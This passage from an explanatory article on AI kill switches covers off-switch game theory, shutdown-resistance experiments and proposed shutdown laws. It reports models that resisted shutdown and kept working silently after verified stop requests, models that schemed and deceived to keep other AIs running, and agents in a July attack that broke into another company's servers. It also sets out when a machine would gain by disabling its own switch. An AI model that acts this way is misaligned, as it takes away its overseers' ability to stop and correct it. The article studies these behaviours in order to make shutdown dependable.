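Papernot expects cutting off computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch as institutions and businesses automate more of their work, because it would also stop all their legitimate uses. He calls the potential costs "enormous". For example, a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent scans would have to go back to sorting them by hand, possibly with fewer staff who remember how. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, considers growing dependence on AI the more concrete danger. He thinks talk of a kill switch can mislead people into worrying about machines with a will of their own.

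The company that owns the switch also has reasons to hesitate. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 averages about $120 million a day. Suppose that shutting down its models for a day would lose the company that much and its customers another $880 million, but would prevent $200 billion of damage if a disaster was under way. Counting everyone's losses, the shutdown is worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 0.5%. But if Anthropic expected to pay only $5 billion of the damage and none of its customers' losses, it would gain from the shutdown only once the chance passed 2.4%, so it would wait until disaster was nearly five times as likely. Vermeer likewise argues that companies have weak incentives to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build.

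Practice could make a shutdown less disruptive. ControlAI proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. That is ten minutes a year, or about 0.002% of the time, far less than many online services already lose to faults. A hospital would learn from a drill which of its systems fail without AI, at a time when it could turn them back on. A five-minute drill wouldn't show whether the hospital could manage without AI for a week, so it would also need to run its own longer tests.

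### Why a machine might leave the switch alone

Cutting the power stops an AI system whether or not it cooperates. Its cooperation matters if it could act before anyone reached the switch, or if the switch is only an instruction that the system has to carry out.

An agent could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay on, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Co-author Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper proposes building a machine that pursues what a person wants but is unsure what that is.

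In their game, the machine has an action in mind. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, in which case the person either allows it or switches the machine off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with a chance of 0.8 and −20 with a chance of 0.2. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

A person who judges correctly will allow the action when it is good and switch the machine off, which is worth 0, when it is bad. Waiting for the person's decision is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the machine gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, because the person's decision gives the machine information it lacks.

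People make mistakes, however. If the person judges wrongly with chance e, a good action goes ahead with chance 1 − e and a bad one with chance e. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This falls to 4 when e is one third. When e is higher, the machine does better, by the person's own standards, if it ignores the switch. Ignoring it can be the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

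The margin shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. The table keeps the values of +10 and −20 and changes only how likely the machine thinks the good outcome is:

| Chance that the action is good | Worth of acting at once | Worth of waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
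| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

This result is a problem for advanced AI because a very capable machine will often have good reason to be confident in its own judgement. Even a careful person then makes too many mistakes for the machine to gain by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. A designer could in principle work out when such a machine would defer, but would need to know what it believes.

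### Where the argument can fail

The machine in the game has the same goal as the person and reasons about it without error. These are strong assumptions, and a switch is most needed for a machine that doesn't meet them.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single programming error makes a machine unresponsive to instructions. A risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe one is always worth 1. In one machine out of ten, a reversed sign makes the −50 outcome look like +54. That machine rates the risky action above the safe one in every case, so no instruction will change its choice. As a result, 50 is lost in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the machines gain in the remaining cases.

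Carey then adds a fixed rule that makes the machine shut down when told to. The person can now order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty machine can avoid reaching the point where the rule applies. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't help, because a working machine would then shut itself down too. Making it exactly indifferent to shutdown is fragile, since it would avoid the switch if doing so gave it even the slightest advantage.

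In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite the default incentive to resist. They wanted such a system to tolerate shutdown, avoid manipulating its programmers, repair a broken shutdown button, and stay correctable as it changed. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve was a machine that had no preference between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

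Philosophers have found problems even when the machine's goals are right. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant's estimate of the booking's value to her ranges from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. That advantage disappears if the assistant mishears her answer more than about 1.2% of the time.

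Neth also questions whether a machine would always choose to gather information. A designer might sensibly build one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but such a machine can prefer to avoid information that might mislead it. A machine can also prefer to avoid information if it isn't certain that it will draw the right conclusion from it, and no real computer can be certain of that.

Machines will also often know things that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that this can give a machine a reason to disable its switch even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, an agent might be deleting a hospital's files because it has found that they are infected. An administrator who sees only the deletions would reasonably stop it. If the agent foresaw this, it might disable its switch first.

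These results show that good intentions aren't a dependable substitute for a switch the machine can't affect. They don't show that real AI systems will resist being switched off, since nobody builds language models as perfect calculators of human welfare. Carey concludes that safety should rest on one small component that engineers can check thoroughly. This seems right, and it is how engineers treat emergency stops on other machines.

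### Agents with no preference about when they stop

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers how to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise do their work well. Thornley proves that agents satisfying some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. An agent usually expects to achieve either more or less by staying on than by shutting down, so it has a reason to prevent or cause the pressing.

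His proposed solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose an agent earns money for its user and has an even chance of an early shutdown:

| What the agent does | Earned if it stops early | Earned if it runs on | Chance that it runs on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just works | 5 | 50 | 50% |
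| Spends some effort on avoiding shutdown | 4 | 49 | 99% |

An ordinary agent compares the averages, 27.5 for just working and about 48.6 for avoiding shutdown, so it avoids shutdown. Thornley's agent compares only runs of equal length. Just working earns more in both a short run (5 against 4) and a long one (50 against 49), so the agent doesn't try to avoid shutdown. It behaves as if nothing it did could change when it will stop. The main attraction of the idea is that this would hold even if the agent had bad goals. Trainers can encourage this behaviour by lowering an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. Thornley and others have tried this training on simple agents that collect coins on a grid, and it worked well there.

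Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's approach makes agents less useful. In one of the coin games, an agent can extend its run from two steps to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent does so, while Thornley's picks a length at random, however many coins the longer run offers. A useful assistant sometimes ought to keep itself running, for example by restarting after a crash. Whether the loss of usefulness is acceptable depends on how often real work requires an agent to keep itself running, and the coin games can't measure that.

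*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent gained control of its off button, it would press the button instead of harming anyone. But an agent without access to the button might misbehave until people pressed it. For this reason, Thornley rules out causing a shutdown as well as preventing one.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as serious as Thornley and others suggest. A request to stop is evidence that something may be badly wrong, so it gives an agent that cares at all about people's wishes a new reason to comply. He sees a large gap between an agent that doesn't always do what people want and one that would continue towards a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a fair criticism of the theorems, because they leave out the request. But it assumes that agents give enough weight to what people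 want, and many of the July agents carried on after noting that they were out of bounds.

### The first shutdown experiments

Thorstad describes a 2025 test of thirteen models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable models in the group, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

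The researchers had not told the models to prefer shutdown to finishing their work. When they added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers explained that the instruction applied even if the work was unfinished. Its resistance fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over literally any other instruction.

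Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. In their version of the experiment, which tested three models, they gave shutdown priority and explained exactly how to comply. Resistance fell to zero and stayed there even when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is when a survival instinct should have been strongest.

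This is good evidence that the models' behaviour was aimed at finishing a task rather than surviving. It is less reassuring for an operator, who needs the agent to stop whatever its reason for continuing. The theory of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also predicts resistance from agents whose only goal is to complete their task. But the DeepMind result shows that in 2025 clear instructions could overcome such resistance, at least in one artificial test with nothing important at stake.

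### Results from 2026

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses reported that models also acted to keep other models running. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, in invented situations where following an order would shut down another AI (Toback, 2026, *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*). The models sometimes defied the order, and some schemed and deceived to do so (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). The researchers suggested that models may have copied a protective instinct from human writing, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (Fortune, 2026). If this behaviour carries over to real work, it would be a problem for any company that relies on one AI to shut down another.

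The broadest test of recent models is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and recorded what the model did next. The agent could check a digital signature to verify that the request came from its operator. Seven models were tested on two sets of benchmark tasks and one set of real developers' sessions, with 50 items in each set, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 trials. Models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% on the developers' sessions.

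The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the highest rate, in which agents operate a computer through its command line. The last column comes from a separate test without the signature check. In that test, the researchers hid forged stop requests in files the agent was reading, and the agent was supposed to ignore them.

| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a forged request |
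| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If an agent obeys every stop request, anyone who can put text in front of it can halt it, but an agent that distrusts such requests may ignore its own operator. Letting models check a signature on the request helped most of them a great deal, and Fable 5's failure rate fell from 23% to zero. Companies could adopt this inexpensive fix now.

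In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed that the stop request was genuine. Some agents said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was warned that its budget was running out and ordered to stop, it took this as a reason to hurry. When there was no signature to check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning that the agent kept working without refusing or asking for more time. An operator therefore has to watch what an agent does after a stop request, not just read its reply.

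Even at GPT-5.6 Sol's low rate of 0.3%, a request sent to 1,000 agents would leave about three of them working. The worst result came from Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights anyone can download. With 27 billion weights, it is small enough to run on one powerful chip. Its developer could train a more obedient version but couldn't replace the copies people already have.

Biyani and colleagues did more than most to make their test resemble real work. They asked two other models how likely each transcript was to be a test. Transcripts based on developers' sessions were rated 79% likely on average, close to the 81% for transcripts of genuine use, while benchmark transcripts were rated 95% or higher. This makes the low rate in the developers' sessions more believable, although the models under test may judge differently.

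The test measures only what an agent does once a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. The test also covers only goals that people gave the agents, not goals the agents might have picked up in training. The results are encouraging for ordinary interruptions, but they are much weaker evidence of how a misaligned system that had planned ahead would behave.

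### Reassurance, true and false

Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said in an interview reported by Zee News that a kill switch "probably would work on a lot of AIs for now". He warned that many switches would be needed because data centres are big, and that the approach might soon fail if a swarm of agents had already spread across the internet. Jack Clark of Anthropic suggested, also in September, that kill switches may need to be mandatory. A bill before Congress would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

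Others object to the idea of a single switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that he would call a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions", meaning ways to stop, isolate or safely scale back a system. He thinks companies without the right policies beforehand would have no hope of making it work. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, finds the idea reductive because AI consists of so many connected technologies.

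Coxon and the sceptics disagree less than they seem to, because he is talking about a system in a known place and they are mostly talking about other cases. The danger is that people will hear only his first sentence. President Trump has said that we will "always have something to stop them", and described it as "a little gear". A switch that would stop nine out of ten dangerous incidents would cut the harm to a tenth if companies otherwise behaved as before. But if they ran ten times as many risky experiments because they trusted the switch, the harm would return to its original level.

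An off switch is most dependable when an agent runs only on its developer's own machines, has no copies elsewhere, does work that can safely wait, and has been noticed by someone. Many failures of today's agents fit this description, so a tested switch is well worth having. It is least dependable against an agent that hides what it is doing, a model whose weights are already public, or a service that a hospital can't do without. A company learns very little about those cases by testing its switch on an obedient agent in one building.

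### What stopping can't undo

Even a switch that works perfectly can't undo what an AI system has already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, since other people and systems may already have acted on what the AI produced. If an agent has published stolen medical records, shutting it down won't make them private again. Nor will it take back a working weapon design that others already have, or remove criminals' knowledge of a flaw in widely used software.

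The agent may also have left things behind for other agents to use, as the July agents did. So staff who shut down an agent still have to find out what it changed, replace every password it could have seen and restore damaged files from backups it couldn't reach. This can take weeks, but is faster if the agent's records are intact and those backups exist.

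## Who could order a shutdown

The US government has already made a company take frontier models offline, although it has no law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic trained a filter to block the method, and Fable 5 returned to service worldwide on 1 July.

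The department did not publish its order or specify its legal basis, as Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*. Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear statutory process. The United States has no such process, and few other places have a well-developed one. Perez, a law professor, examined 40 laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when a stopped system may restart.

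### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to stop those systems.

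The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Training a model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 83 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $167 million, so the bill would cover the model. At $1, it would cost about $83 million and fall below the threshold. The bill doesn't specify whether to use the price at the time of training or a later one.

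The bill would cover a company only if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the bill would not cover a model released this summer until next year at the earliest, because that model earned nothing last year. The department would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so it could close gaps like this one.

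Covered companies would need to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Gentler measures include slowing the model, disabling one capability, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), lists slowing among the abilities companies must keep, but under the bill's text the department only has to consider requiring it.

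The department could issue an order once it had determined that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
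- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The definition of loss of control is very broad. An agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. If a company ran a million jobs a day and this happened in one in 10,000, it would have to report 100 incidents a day, each within 15 days of learning about it.

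The bill is also narrower than its supporters suggest, because it allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised it for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but the text uses that phrase only for the measures that companies should be ready to take.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might restrict only one group of users. According to Anadolu Agency, the company would carry out the order, and the government would have no switch of its own. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and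 confirm that it had complied. Officials could then check its compliance by inspecting its premises or data.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. These fines are small for the companies concerned. Anthropic's revenue is about $120 million a day, so a complete shutdown would cost it six times the maximum fine for refusing. The more serious threat is that the department could ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, where a judge could order it to comply.

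In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. If the bill doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed which of several AI proposals to include in a final law.

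### Applying the bill to the July attack

Lieu's office wrote that the bill addresses the problems caused by the July attack and the June episode. The bill's text makes it doubtful that either would have led to an emergency order.

Nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, and it is unclear whether the bill covers that model. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude it. But in the bill's text, offering a system to others is part of the definition of a covered company, while a system itself only has to pass the compute test. OpenAI sells frontier models, so it would probably be a covered company, and the bill could then apply to all its large models, including those it doesn't release. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the bill applies only to the models a company sells, and the sponsors'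 announcement supports that reading because it refers to "deployed" models.

The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI only began selling in the summer of 2026. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the bill would not have covered Sol either.

The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. The government would have a decent argument that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide whether an attack that starts in a test is still part of the test after it reaches another company.

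Some exclusion is necessary because testers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to report every successful test. Congress could remove most of the doubt by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

Without the exclusion, the attack would count as a loss of control, since the agents were pursuing goals that OpenAI hadn't intended. But a shutdown order would still have come too late. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI connected them with the break-in a week later, and would have had until 4 August to report it. Even if OpenAI had treated its staff's discovery of the message board on 27 June as an incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face's own servers.

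The bill would also have required an ability that OpenAI already had and chose not to use on 27 June. Perez argues that a stop mechanism is an institution as well as a device, because somebody needs the authority to use it and evidence that they should. His example is a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The danger is much harder to see with an AI system, and fewer people have the authority to act.

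Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. When the harm was economic or social, or involved false information, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. For agents and physical harms, the missing element was mostly technical, which supports requiring companies to build the ability to stop their agents. The 80% figure probably exaggerates how rarely people stop AI systems, because a system stopped before it does any harm won't be on a list of harmful incidents.

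The June episode is an even poorer fit. Researchers had shown that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model wasn't pursuing a goal of its own, and Anthropic argued that nobody had shown any harm. The government would probably still have had to use export law.

### California, Europe and Britain

California came close to requiring an off switch two years earlier. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to have a way to carry out a "full shutdown" of a large model before they began training it. The shutdown had to cover training and every copy under the developer's control. Because the duty began before training, the law would have applied to a research model that was expensive enough to qualify, whether or not the company planned to release it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules for only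 the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The EU's AI Act has a stop provision, but it was written for different systems. People overseeing a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A self-driving car that stopped in the fast lane, for example, would not be in a safe state. Perez points out that the Act leaves hard questions unanswered, including what a safe state is and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

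For the most capable general models, the EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks, protect the model and report serious incidents, but it does not explicitly require a stop button. The European Commission can require a company to restrict such a model on the EU market or withdraw it. This is the EU's closest equivalent to a shutdown order for frontier AI, but a model withdrawn from Europe could keep running in the United States.

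The British government rejected a shutdown power altogether, citing a similar limit. Early in September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed such a power in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a Labour MP's version, would let a minister shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency.

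On 11 September the Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. LBC reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) that the Cabinet Office also said companies are responsible for making their products safe, though officials were considering narrower measures for the most serious risks.

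The Cabinet Office is right that the government can't switch off a model in Virginia, but Sobel's proposal concerned systems in British data centres. A minister would have good reason to want a dangerous agent in one of them stopped, whatever was happening abroad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it is better to have off switches than not, but wants British politicians to concentrate on persuading the United States to slow AI development, according to the news site Arab48. Otherwise, he warned, Britain would be "steamrolled" by superintelligences built there (Hale, 2026). The Cabinet Office's argument would be much weaker if the US government made it, because the companies concerned are based in the United States.

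### Objections and replies

Policy analyst Adam Thierer doubts that the government could use a shutdown power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He especially worries about giving the government a kill switch for a technology people use to communicate, because officials could abuse it to restrict speech.

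The broad definition of loss of control makes this worry more serious. Every company's agents sometimes pursue goals that nobody intended, so an administration that disliked a company could probably find an incident to justify an order. The company's first appeal would go to the Secretary who issued the order. It would help that every order must be proportionate and then reported to Congress, but a company might lose a week of business before anyone independent looked at the case.

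Supporters can point out that the government took two models offline in June without any such law, using an unpublished order. A statute would at least require it to name an incident and allow an appeal. This argument is weaker because the bill leaves the older powers under export law in place, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to the old one.

Another fear is that attackers could use the switch. In 2010 a proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because central control might have created a single point of failure. Lieu's bill avoids the most obvious version of this problem because it creates no central switch. Attackers might still break into a company's shutdown system or send it a forged order. A company that serves hospitals would need to protect that system as carefully as its model weights. The bill sets no security standard for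 shutdown systems and doesn't require companies to test them.

Thierer also expects a legal minimum to create a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the government requires instead of competing to be safer. This can happen, but the bill doesn't give companies that comply immunity from lawsuits, so they would still have a financial reason to do more. His comparison with drones is less convincing. He blames years of approvals for America's weak commercial drone industry, but Lieu's bill doesn't require companies to get approval before they release anything.

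Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers in riskier markets. He may be right, but if customers will pay for the ability to shut agents down, companies have a reason to build it without a law, at least where those customers would suffer the harm.

An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, and that shutting them all down would do more damage than one faulty agent. He would rather know which systems each agent can reach and cut off its access to one system without affecting the others. That is a good reason to start with the gentler measures, as the bill allows, but a last resort is still needed when nobody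 can tell which agents are at fault.

### Whether a shutdown power would slow development

Lieu's bill is mainly for responding to emergencies. It doesn't limit how large a model a company may train or how soon it may start the next one.

An order could still slow research if it took away a model that the company's own researchers were using. The June controls applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. If researchers had to use an older model for 19 days, the time from the June order to Fable 5's worldwide return, and worked at 80% of their usual speed, they would fall behind by about four days. A company might also test a model for longer before release to avoid an order, but that would delay customers' access more than the company's research.

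The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Officials could use this power on a model like the one behind the July attack while it was still in training, without waiting for anyone to die. But they would need convincing evidence that a catastrophe was close, and the company would hold most of it.

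The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would stop particular models for particular reasons, so even that power would not set a general pace for the industry. But an order under Lieu's bill could last a long time, because the bill sets no time limit and doesn't say what a company must show before it can restart a model. In June Anthropic had a specific fault to fix, and fixed it in under three weeks. If the fault were a tendency to pursue unintended goals, there might be no known way to prove it was gone. The Secretary would then have to choose between allowing a model that might still be dangerous and keeping it switched off indefinitely.
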